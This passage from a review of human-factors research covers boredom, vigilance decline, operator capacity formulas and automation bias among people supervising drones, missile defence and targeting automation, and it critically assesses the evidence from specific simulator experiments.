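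*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) probably describes the same experiment as Hart. The length of the watch and the three prompting intervals match, and both works found that people were distracted almost half the time. In both, the winner concentrated for most of the session and the runner-up kept switching between the task and something else. Mastracchio and colleagues write that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, whereas Hart's figures show three of the five, but a different scoring method could explain this. The two works should count as one piece of evidence until someone shows that the data are separate.

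A later experiment on the same simulator produced very different behaviour. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students each complete two four-hour sessions, one with sounds meant to draw attention back to the screen. The students gave the task their undivided attention 64 percent of the time and were distracted for only 12 percent. The sounds made no clear difference to these shares. The students scored low on a boredom-proneness questionnaire, averaging 7.8 out of 28, compared with about 10.5 for Americans in general. They also had six targets to find instead of four, could not make phone calls and received $400, while Hart paid $125 for one session. Any of these differences might have affected their attention. Results varied so much between the two groups of volunteers that 44 percent is a poor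 guide to how often a serving crew looks away.

The MIT students watched less once they were familiar with the task. Their undivided attention fell to 58 percent in the second session, and several explained that they now knew how little monitoring the task needed. A pilot who has sat through hundreds of uneventful shifts may be even more convinced that the job needs little monitoring.

### Whether distraction does harm

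Hart scored people on how quickly they found targets and destroyed hostile ones, and on how many they dealt with. The top scorer, a 19-year-old student, gave the task her undivided attention 75 percent of the time and was distracted 12 percent of the time. The runner-up scored almost as well but was distracted 37 percent of the time, and the people in sixth and seventh place were distracted about 70 percent of the time. Across all the volunteers, those who gave the task more undivided attention tended to score better, but the correlation was a modest 0.37 and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

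The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen. He turned round to check on his vehicles about 42 times an hour. The woman he was arguing with looked at her own laptop whenever he turned round, and she did not finish among the top performers. Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

Whether an operator can safely look away depends heavily on how slowly things happen. In Hart's simulation a target appeared once an hour and the vehicles moved slowly across the map, so looking away for a minute and a half did almost no harm. An air-defence operator who looked away for as long could lose most of the time available to respond to a missile. Hart also did not tell anyone how often to look away. The runner-up may have done well because he understood the simulation and knew when he could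 safely ignore it. If so, teaching his habit to someone less able would not help.

Results varied widely among the 30 volunteers. More than a third destroyed both hostile targets, but five destroyed neither in four hours. Hart compared them with people who had used the same software in busy ten-minute sessions, where nobody destroyed all five available targets but everyone destroyed at least one. She concluded that low workload improves some people's performance and worsens others'. The comparison is loose, because destroying two targets in four hours is a very different job from destroying five in ten minutes. Still, an armed force would have good reason to worry if one person in six destroyed nothing, even if the group did well on average.

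It is less clear whether people reacted more slowly as the hours passed. Mastracchio and colleagues write that reaction times "generally decreased across the 4 h", as did the ability to maintain directed attention. Taken literally, this means people responded faster while paying less attention, which is possible if they were still learning the software. But the sentence groups reaction times with an ability that got worse, so it may mean that reactions slowed, and it should not count as evidence in either direction.

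### When accuracy starts to fall

Hart's hourly figures could not reveal a drop in the first few minutes. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, divided the watch into quarter-hours. They tested 22 American soldiers, 21 of them men, in a simulator that the Army uses to train drone crews. The soldiers did not have to be drone operators. They watched symbols on a map, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. They did this for two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19 events a minute, with a 15-minute break between. The design reversed the order half the time, so that tiredness from the first part would not always affect the same condition.

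In the slower condition, the soldiers answered about 92 percent of events correctly in the first 15 minutes and 88 percent in the next 15. Accuracy then stayed at roughly 80 percent for the rest of the two hours. In the faster condition, it averaged about 91 percent and did not change reliably. Response times for the two conditions combined rose from 1.04 seconds in the first quarter-hour to 1.21 in the second and 1.28 in the third, then began to level off.

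The evidence that a quiet watch is worse than a busy one is thin. In their main analysis, which included both conditions, Kelley and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy. The decline in the slower condition appeared when they analysed that condition separately, and it only just reached significance. On a second day of testing, accuracy declined in the faster condition too. They also write that the soldiers responded more slowly when there was less to do, but the average response times they print are shorter in the slower condition (1.05 seconds) than in the faster one (1.45 seconds).

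Kelley and colleagues counted only correct answers, so their results cannot show whether the soldiers lost sensitivity or became more cautious. The researchers also banned caffeine for at least 16 hours before a session, which could have contributed to the decline because regular coffee drinkers might concentrate badly by then.

A larger experiment at the University of Central Florida found a later decline. The researchers trained 131 psychology students for about an hour and then had them supervise four simulated drones for two hours. A task came up about twice a minute. The students mainly checked images from the drones with the help of automation, but they also watched for unidentified aircraft, checked warning lights, answered chat messages and did a few other small tasks.

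In one task, the students counted green diamonds among other shapes in an image, and the automation suggested a number. In the other, called weapon release, each image contained up to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in their proportions and gun barrel length. The automation put red boxes around the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the opposite. The automation was right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 students and 60 percent of the time for the other 64.

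The table gives the change in accuracy on the weapon-release task since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. A negative number means accuracy fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one.

| Minutes into the watch | Automation right 86.7% of the time | Automation right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
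| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Students with the less reliable automation performed steadily for about 45 minutes, apart from a small early dip, then did much worse for an hour before recovering completely in the final 15 minutes. The other group also did badly for part of the second hour, but for a shorter time. Accuracy at counting diamonds held up much better in the second hour.

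Questionnaires before and after the session also showed a drop of 1.31 standard deviations in the students' task engagement, a mixture of energy, motivation and alertness. Distress did not rise, and the students rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100. This combination resembles passive fatigue, and it developed even though the students had something to do roughly every 30 seconds.

The researchers suggested that the work, though light, slowly drained the students' attentional resources. On this view, the harder image task suffered first, and the unreliable automation made matters worse because it left the students more to work out for themselves. The students also let more images expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes, which suggests that they were trying less hard. Their recovery fits reduced effort better than depletion. They improved without any rest, as Mackworth's participants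 did after the telephone message, and they knew that they would soon be finished because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes.

Some of the ups and downs probably have nothing to do with fatigue. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, and the reliability of the automation varied a little between periods. Accuracy at counting diamonds dropped in both groups after 15 minutes, recovered, and dropped again after 45. Fatigue would not normally come and go like this, but a few difficult images at the same points in both groups' sessions could produce the pattern. The long slump with unreliable automation is harder to explain this way, though a single row of the table is weak evidence.

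### Why the onset differs

These experiments put the start of the decline at about 15 minutes, about 45 minutes, or some time between the first hour and the second. These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things during different jobs.

| Experiment | What the person had to do | What the researchers measured | When it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Supervise four slow vehicles, with one new target an hour | Undivided attention, by the hour | From the first hour to the third |
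| Kelley and colleagues, slower condition | Notice changes on a map, with four events a minute | Correct answers, by the quarter-hour | After 15 minutes, level by 45 |
| University of Central Florida, less reliable automation | Check images and do other small jobs, about two a minute | Correct strike decisions, by the quarter-hour | Mainly after 45 minutes |

The soldiers and the students most likely differed because a short lapse mattered more in the soldiers' task. A soldier who looked away as a symbol changed might find no sign of the change on looking back, whereas a student who daydreamed for five seconds would still find the picture of tanks waiting in the queue. In a task like the students', lapses can therefore become more common for some time before accuracy falls. A sensor operator watching for someone to slip through a doorway has a job more like the soldiers', while a reviewer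 with a queue of proposed targets has one more like the students'.

Variety may also have delayed the decline. The soldiers had a single job, but the Florida students moved between pictures, text and sounds, and the researchers suggested that this can let one kind of attention recover while another is in use. Difficulty probably mattered too, since over the same two hours the students got worse at telling tanks apart but counted diamonds about as well as before.

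Even the slower condition in the soldiers' experiment was far from quiet, with four events a minute, or 480 in two hours. A sound also prompted the soldiers to rate their workload every two minutes. Most of them gave the same rating every time, so the researchers had to discard the ratings. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that real event rates are often lower and less regular than theirs. Their figure of 15 minutes applies to a steady stream of small changes and should not be used to set the length of a drone watch.

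### Relying on the automation less

The Florida researchers expected tired students to rely more on the automation, because accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking it. They measured reliance as the share of images on which a student chose the automation's recommendation. On the weapon-release task, this share fell over the two hours, and fell further in the group with the less reliable automation. The students agreed with the automation too often at the start and too seldom by the end, relative to how often it was right.

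The researchers attribute the result to the extra task of judging the automation. A tired student may have saved effort by ignoring the recommendation and just looking at the tanks. The students could also have lost trust as they saw more of the automation's mistakes, particularly the group whose automation was wrong four times in ten.

Careless errors would produce part of the same pattern. Suppose a student's own accuracy slips from 90 to 70 percent, independently of the automation's errors. Agreement with the more reliable automation would then fall from 79 to 65 percent, even if the student's attitude to it had not changed. Agreement with the less reliable automation would fall only from 58 to 54 percent. Since the larger observed fall was in the group with the less reliable automation, careless errors are probably not the main explanation there.

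Students who agreed less with the automation did not necessarily make safer decisions, because it sometimes recommended against a strike and overruling it then meant authorising one. The lower agreement does count against the expectation that a tired operator will approve whatever the machine recommends, but this automation made frequent and noticeable mistakes. Operators would have far fewer reasons to disregard targeting software that is right 99 times in 100.

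### A sudden attack after a long wait

In all the experiments described so far, the work came at a fairly steady pace. An air-defence crew has a harder task, because it may have to go from near idleness to responding to an attack within seconds. Boyer tested this in *The impact of rapid transitions in mental workload* with 30 people who monitored a simulated missile defence for three hours. Missiles came in twice during the session, and each time the participant had 100 seconds to assign defences to them. The first attack came after 40, 100 or 160 minutes and was either easy or hard.

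Boyer also measured blood flow at the front of the brain by shining near-infrared light through the forehead. The light shows how much oxygen the blood carries, and a stronger response usually means this part of the brain is working harder. People whose first attack came at 100 minutes showed a weaker response than those attacked earlier or later. Those who faced a hard attack at 100 minutes performed worst. *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* (Boyer, Cummings and colleagues, 2015) describes the people who did worst as being at the point of lowest engagement and readiness.

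The group attacked at 160 minutes did not do worst, as it should have if waiting simply wore people out. One possible reason is that these people knew roughly how long the session would last, and after more than two and a half hours without an attack, they may have guessed that one was coming. The Florida students' recovery near the end of their session would fit this explanation. The result may instead be due to chance, since each starting time would have had only ten people if the groups were equal. Attentiveness just before the attack, video-game use and agreeableness, a personality trait, were among the best predictors of performance.

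A rise in workload does not always harm performance. In another drone-control simulator, people performed better when their workload rose during the session, whether gradually or suddenly, than when it stayed constant. The researchers thought people might be adjusting their effort to the demand. An operator can probably adjust to a rush of ordinary work within a minute or so, but a missile attack may be over before the operator has adjusted.

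Boyer's experiment is the closest of these to the work of an air-defence crew, and the Missile Defense Agency helped to fund it. It leaves out the harder part of that job in a crowded sky, which is deciding whether an object is a missile. It also cannot show what happens after weeks without a launch.

### Giving the operator something to do

Two shorter experiments suggest that people stay alert if they can act on what they see. In 2005 Gunn and colleagues, including Joel Warm, asked people to detect threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about 32 minutes. Detection declined as the mission went on. In a 2007 follow-up by Parsons, Warm and colleagues, people could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and detection did not decline.

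The second version changed several things at once. Destroying the threat gave people a reason to look for it, a small physical task and some control over events. It may also have shown them that they had detected something real. Hancock's argument that the decrement comes from being made to watch without any control would predict this result, but so would a theory based on motivation. To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to introduce them one at a time. Commanders could already use the idea, for instance by telling a sensor operator what came of each report. With weapons, however, someone who stays alert because detections lead to shooting may also become keener to find something to shoot. An experiment would need to count false alarms to rule that out.

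On the second day of their experiment, Kelley and colleagues gave some soldiers an unrelated extra task, keeping the drone's camera on a target by hand while they watched the map. Another group wore a visor with a bright blue-green light for five minutes before the watch and again during the break. A third group did neither. Accuracy seemed to recover in the second hour for the soldiers who had used the light, and in the last 15 minutes for those with the extra task, but none of the individual comparisons was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Delays caused by COVID-19 had left them with 20 usable participants, ten in one group and five in each of the others. A comparison of two groups of five can reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly two standard deviations, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether either remedy works.

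Among Hart's volunteers, those who gave themselves more to do by intervening in the system found targets faster and destroyed hostile ones sooner. But their interventions worsened target tracking, which was mostly automated. For each additional percentage point of time a person spent intervening, the vehicles tracked targets for about 0.6 percentage points less of the available time. Watching closely without intervening helped slightly. Busier people also answered questions about the mission less accurately. A bored operator who makes adjustments to stay awake can therefore make a well-functioning system worse.

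### Choosing people who can stand the boredom

Some people coped much better than others, which raises the question of whether a certain type of person suits the job. MIT News reported that conscientiousness was common among the best performers in the four-hour experiment. Mary Cummings, who supervised Hart's research, warned that such people might hesitate when the time came to fire. The regular video-game players in Hart's data, of whom there were only ten, did worse at destroying hostile targets, perhaps because they were used to constant stimulation.

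The other experiments give little support for selecting operators by personality. Among the 131 Florida students, no personality trait predicted performance better than chance. The best and worst performers among the nine MIT students were equally prone to boredom, according to the questionnaire. Temporary states predicted performance somewhat better. Florida students who were more distressed at the end of the session tended to have made less accurate strike decisions with the unreliable automation, though doing badly may have caused the distress. If a person's state on the day matters more than their personality, a unit would gain more from checking on its operators during a watch than from testing applicants.

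### From volunteers to serving crews

Most of these volunteers had an hour or two of training and no career at stake. Real crews know their equipment, trust the people they work with and understand the possible consequences of a mistake, all of which should help them stay attentive. But a volunteer finds even a dull simulator fairly new and can be confident that the researchers have planned something to happen. Someone on a hundredth uneventful shift has neither advantage. It is therefore impossible to say whether experiments on students overstate or understate the problem.

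Sleep is another difference. Kelley and colleagues required participants to have slept at least six hours the night before and excluded anyone with a medical condition that affects sleep or attention. Their results are useful for testing theories about fatigue from the task itself, but they don't show what happens when an operator is also short of sleep at four in the morning.

Knowing when an experiment will end may affect how well people keep watch. The Florida students could see their drones approach the finish, and a timeline in Hart's simulator went grey half an hour before the end to show that nothing more would happen. A real crew also knows when its shift ends, but the end may be eight hours away. If people pace themselves, their attention may recover near the end of a two-hour experiment, when a real crew would still have six hours to go. None of these experiments lasted longer than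 four hours, so they did not test the second half of an eight-hour shift.

The simulators in Hart's and the Florida experiments also used management by consent. Counts of targets found and images checked can't show how often a bored operator would fail to use a veto under management by exception, especially if the system had always been right before.

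## Experiments on supervising many vehicles at once

Armed forces could give a bored operator more drones to supervise, but it is hard to know how many is too many. After two decades of research, estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise still run from two to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the person has to do for each vehicle. Redirecting a missile that otherwise flies itself takes far less attention than navigating a drone and searching its video.

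### How overload arises

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, assume that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, however fast they switch between problems. Suppose an operator is replanning one drone's route when a second drone reports a failing sensor and a third drifts towards an enemy radar. The second drone waits in a queue until the operator is free. The operator then needs time to recall where it was heading and why, a delay known as a switching cost. The third drone may wait longest, because the operator has not yet noticed that anything is wrong.

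Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long people took to reorient themselves after switching drones, because their software recorded which drone a person was working on but not when the person understood the situation again. They measured the other delays, and the largest was the time lost to unnoticed problems.

Cummings and Mitchell note that both boredom and overload can make an operator overlook a vehicle. A few more vehicles might therefore make a bored operator more observant, while many more would have the opposite effect. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found evidence of the overload effect. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of inattention. When they added this relationship to a computer simulation of the operator, it matched their data better and made better predictions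 for other combinations of vehicles.

### The capacity formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can run. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after someone last attended to it, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again. In their example, a robot travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time lasts until it stops, and its interaction time is the time the person spends choosing a new direction.

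One robot takes up this share of the person's time:

share = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

The number of identical robots that would fill all of the person's time is 1 divided by that share:

vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 300 seconds without help and then needs 30 seconds of attention, it takes up 30 of every 330 seconds, or one eleventh of the operator's time. The formula gives 300 / 30 + 1 = 11 drones. With 11 drones, the operator would be busy all the time, and each drone would have to need help exactly when the operator finished with another.

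Olsen and Goodrich did not expect real teams to reach this limit. Interactions take longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to remember about each one. Extra robots are no use if there are only two targets to reach, or if the robots block each other's way. A designer can also lengthen the neglect time by making the robot slower, which raises the calculated capacity without increasing the work done. The neglect time also depends partly on the person, because people often step in before the robot needs them, for instance when they see it heading into a dead end, and they do so sooner if they do not trust it.

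Researchers can measure capacity directly by adding robots until the team stops improving. This takes many trials, so Olsen and Goodrich also suggested giving people more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used the formula in reverse, calculating interaction effort from the measured number of robots. This is a sensible way to compare two control screens, but it can't test the formula because it assumes the formula is correct. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) applied tolerable neglect more widely, to work out how operators could use the time freed up by a more autonomous robot.

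### Correcting for waiting

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 30 seconds before the operator starts to help it, the estimate falls from 11 to 300 / 60 + 1 = 6. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person will manage.

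The correction makes most sense for the time before an operator notices a problem, because that time is lost. It is harder to justify for time in a queue, when a drone waits because the operator is helping another one. The formula already counts that help as interaction time, so counting it again as waiting makes the estimate too low.

To see how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or officer cadets. The drones flew their routes by themselves, but each person had to change the plan when targets or threats changed, and answer a commander's questions. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

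Three participants used each of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule as a table of text, and the second drew it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. In these three versions, the person also had to arm and fire the weapons. The fourth version armed and fired them automatically unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, an approach called management by exception.

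Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because of unnoticed problems, 82 seconds while the person worked out and sent a solution, and 35 seconds in queues. Typically, the person forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area. These lapses caused 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the estimated capacity in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version of the software. It fell by 36 percent even under management by exception, where the person had the least to do.

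The version that warned of busy periods did surprisingly badly. Whenever its users had a free moment, they tried to ease the predicted bottlenecks by asking to reschedule attacks. A recommended change sometimes removed one conflict but created another. While users worked on the schedule, they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the session. According to the corrected formula, they could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

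Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found a similar problem in a different simulation, where software proposed new plans at one of three rates. Rapid replanning raised workload and made the whole system perform worse. Some operators caused these problems themselves by ignoring the software's prompts and frequently ordering new plans. Experienced video-game players cooperated more with the software and performed better. In Hart's quiet four-hour watch, however, gamers had done worse at destroying hostile targets, so people who suit a busy control station may not suit a dull one.

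The figure of 67 percent needs some care. Every participant had four drones, so the fall in the number of vehicles a person could control because of waiting was calculated rather than observed. Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The researchers also assumed that anyone who did nothing while a problem existed had not noticed it. Someone thinking about the problem without touching the mouse would have counted as unaware, so the true share of unnoticed problems may be lower.

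### Bunched requests and the 70 percent limit

Several vehicles can need help at the same time. The table gives the results of a standard queueing calculation for the same drones, assuming that requests come at random and that the two times vary widely around their averages of 300 and 30 seconds. The calculation leaves out inattention and the effects of switching between vehicles.

| Drones | Time the operator spends interacting | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
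|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 27% | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 59% | 52% | 25 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 64 seconds |

With seven drones, the operator is free two-fifths of the time, but half of all requests still wait. With 11, the average wait for help is twice as long as the help itself. Idle time keeps the queues short, but managers who see an operator idle for part of each hour may mistakenly conclude that there is room for more vehicles.

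Engineers often allow for this by limiting utilization to 70 percent. In the example, each drone takes up about 9 percent of the operator's time, so the limit permits seven drones (64 percent) but not eight (73 percent). There is no good reason to apply both this limit and the waiting-time correction, since they partly allow for the same delays.

The main evidence for the limit is an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect missiles in flight to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks. The missiles flew themselves, and each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 of them. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops once people are busy more than 70 percent of the time, and suggested that the figure might apply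 to other jobs. They pointed to a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

An experiment with only three fleet sizes can show that something goes wrong between 12 and 16 missiles, but it can't locate the threshold very precisely. Cummings and Mitchell cite two other works in support of 70 percent, but in the queueing table delays lengthen steadily up to that point, with no sharp break there. The 70 percent limit is probably best treated as a rule of thumb for jobs in which a short delay does little harm.

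The figure also depends on whether utilization includes monitoring. Cummings and Mitchell count perceiving and thinking about a task as busy time, so a sensor operator who stares at a video feed for an hour could be at nearly 100 percent. Researchers in the work that Sibley and colleagues describe left monitoring out. Their participants did best at moderate utilization and worse at either extreme, so a commander who keeps utilization very low to avoid overload may expose operators to the problems of a quiet watch.

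### What the automation takes over

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier experiments by how much of the job the automation did. In all of them, an autopilot kept the vehicle in stable flight. The experiments differed in whether the person had to navigate and manage the mission.

| What the person did | Most vehicles one person controlled |
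|---|---|
| Navigated a small drone and ran its sensors without automated help | 1 |
| Did the same with help from an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Supervised drones that proposed actions or plans | 4 |
| Managed attacks on air defences, with help from scheduling software | 5 |
| Set goals for munitions that searched for targets together | 8 |
| Redirected missiles that otherwise flew themselves | 12 |

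These numbers agree with the general idea behind the capacity formula. A vehicle that can navigate by itself has a longer neglect time, and a person who only sets goals has shorter interactions. But the comparison is rough, because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues judged the level of automation themselves afterwards, and most of the original researchers had relied on experts to say whether performance was acceptable. All the experiments took place in simulators.

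A commander may also care more about how many vehicles work best for the mission than about the most an operator can control. For the attack on air defences, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model that added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Performance was best with two to four drones and got much worse with more than about five.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarise experiments in which Ruff and colleagues had people control up to four drones with different levels of automation. People performed better, trusted the software more and reported a better grasp of the situation under management by consent than under management by exception. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, and performance got worse.

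This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who estimated that capacity fell least under management by exception. Their automation carried out scheduled steps, such as firing at a planned target within a planned time, and its users still handled the replanning. Automatic action saves a person time when the right action is predictable. When the software often makes mistakes, the person has to check it anyway, and has less time to do so if the veto expires after a few seconds. The experiments by Ruff and colleagues suggest that people can handle approvals for four drones, but don't show that they could keep up with approvals for 20.

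Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues studied smaller drones that needed help with both navigation and sensors. Sound alerts improved only the tasks they related to, while automating one task, such as navigation, also helped with the others. They thought one person might fully control two drones if the automation was reliable. Unreliable automation made this harder, and performance still fell as workload rose even when the automation was perfect. In the formula, checking the automation's work counts as interacting with the vehicle, so faulty automation saves less time than its designers may expect.

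Automation can also appear to increase capacity because people have stopped checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a project by Dunlap that tested four, six and eight armed drones. Each drone could propose a plan, which the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. With more automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. Dunlap's final design gave each operator four drones.

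### One pilot and a hundred delivery drones

One person can supervise a much larger fleet when individual vehicles rarely need attention. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Oregon State University with Wing, a drone delivery company. Six pilots used Wing's control screen to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions. They had 25 to 30 drones in the air in one session and 80 to 100 in the other. In each session, a crewed aircraft approached the area, then two more approached at about the same time, and finally the weather turned bad.

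The researchers estimated workload mainly from sensor readings. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and eye-tracking glasses recorded pupil size, blinking and gaze. A microphone recorded the pilot's voice, a meter measured background noise, and bands on the forearms measured muscle activity. An algorithm turned these signals into separate workload estimates for thinking, seeing, hearing, speaking and movement, and into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score below 20 meant underload, and 60 or more meant overload. The pilots also rated their own workload twice every ten minutes and answered questions about what they expected to happen next.

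Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between the smaller and larger fleets. Workload generally stayed in the normal range, and the pilots understood events well throughout. The researchers concluded that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse.

Six pilots are too few to support such a broad conclusion, because a real difference in workload could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a group that small. All six also supervised the larger fleet second, so practice might have made up for some of the extra demand. And the researchers defined performance as workload, awareness and focus of attention, rather than as whether pilots made the right decisions in time.

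The result is still believable for this job, because the pilots mostly made decisions about the whole fleet. They spent most of their time watching a display of nearby crewed aircraft, and the right response to bad weather was to pause the entire operation, which takes no longer with 100 drones than with 25. The capacity formula is for vehicles that each need separate attention. A military operator who sends a swarm to search a valley gives one order for all of it and might manage a large number of drones. But if each drone then finds a possible target that needs its own approval, the operator has to deal with the drones one at a time.

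*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study of experienced military operators, concluded that one operator could efficiently monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, given suitable automation and indicators. The researchers acknowledged that this was only part of a mission and that managing the sensors needed separate study.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* tried to separate watching from intervening, which most earlier studies had mixed together. Its 24 participants each monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburb. Coventry University reports that five vehicles were enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. People could watch 15 drones but only five cars, probably because an indicator light can show an operator that an engine is healthy, whereas someone watching a car in a busy street has to look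 at the street. A sensor operator's job of searching live video is more like watching the cars.

### What the formula leaves out

The capacity formula treats the neglect, interaction and waiting times as constant throughout a shift, but an operator may take much longer to notice problems in the sixth hour than in the first. Suppose the drones in the earlier example wait 10 seconds for a fresh operator and 60 seconds for a tired one. The corrected formula then gives eight drones at the start of the shift and four at the end. A unit that sets the number from a short trial with rested people could give its crews twice as many drones as they can handle by the end of the night.

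The experiments can't supply realistic figures for this, because they were too short and mostly too busy. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted half an hour and the Wing sessions an hour. Sibley and colleagues note that most research on supervisory control gives people six or seven tasks a minute, often after brief training. That pace is useful for measurement, but it leaves out missions on which several drones fly for hours without incident. Someone supervising six drones on such a mission may be as bored as someone supervising one, and could miss problems on any of the six.

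The formula also leaves out mistakes. If one in five interactions fails and the operator has to repeat it, the average interaction in the example grows from 30 seconds to 37.5, and the estimate falls from 11 drones to nine. Unnoticed mistakes raise the estimate. The formula would give a capacity of 61 drones for an operator who approves every proposed strike in five seconds without looking at the evidence. A military that used it to set crew sizes would therefore need to measure interaction times from people who were making good decisions.

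*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) takes accuracy into account with a mathematical model in which an operator examines evidence from one place after another and decides whether anything unusual is there. The chance of a correct decision rises with the time spent, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Every item loses value while it waits in the queue. The software suggests how long to spend on each item by weighing the gain in accuracy against the value the waiting items would lose, which is greater when more items are waiting.

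In this model, a very brief look gains little, so when the queue is long, skipping an item can be better than rushing it. For a target reviewer, this makes sense only under management by consent, because under management by exception a skipped proposal would go ahead unchecked. The model is based on theory rather than a test of its advice in combat conditions, so it does not show how real operators behave under this pressure.

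The formula also assumes identical vehicles. Nehme, Meckeci and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that most earlier studies made the same assumption. An operator with a scout, two bombers and a boat has to remember different controls and limits for each type, which probably slows switching between them. The mixed fleets that armed forces now want could therefore be harder to supervise than the same number of identical vehicles.

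Averages are least useful in air defence, where many tracks can appear together. Suppose an operator has to judge 12 tracks an hour and needs 20 seconds for each. That is four minutes of work, or a utilization of about 7 percent, so by any of these rules the operator could take on much more. But if all 12 tracks appear at once, the last one waits three minutes and 40 seconds. Boyer's volunteers had 100 seconds to respond to a simulated missile attack, and in that time this operator would have judged five of the 12 tracks.

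## Experiments on approving machine recommendations

An operator with 12 tracks on the screen and time to judge only five can still deal with them all by approving whatever the computer recommends. People also approve without checking when they have time to spare, usually because the machine has been right so often that checking seems pointless. Experiments show that people find it harder to catch a machine's failures when its performance is steady. In one experiment on tiredness, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated aid more carefully than people tested during the day.

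### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. Suppose targeting software is wrong once in 100 proposals and a proper check takes 30 seconds. A reviewer who checks everything works for 50 minutes to find one error. If the reviewer skips checks, nothing bad happens for a while, and skipping them begins to seem safe.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare, even for someone who is looking for them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools among other overlapping objects, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did, partly because they gave up looking sooner. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as the software improves.

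Time pressure gives people another reason to accept a machine's recommendations, and those who accept them for this reason may not trust the machine at all. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had volunteers match missiles to missions and changed the time requirements towards the end, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They expected people under pressure to rely more on the automation to cope with the extra work.

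The control screen can encourage approval too. Under management by exception, an operator approves by doing nothing. Management by consent can have a similar effect if approval takes one click but rejection requires a written reason. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) raises the concern that decision support systems can also weaken a person's sense of responsibility for the outcome. A reviewer who feels the computer made the decision has less reason to examine it.

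### Steady and changing reliability

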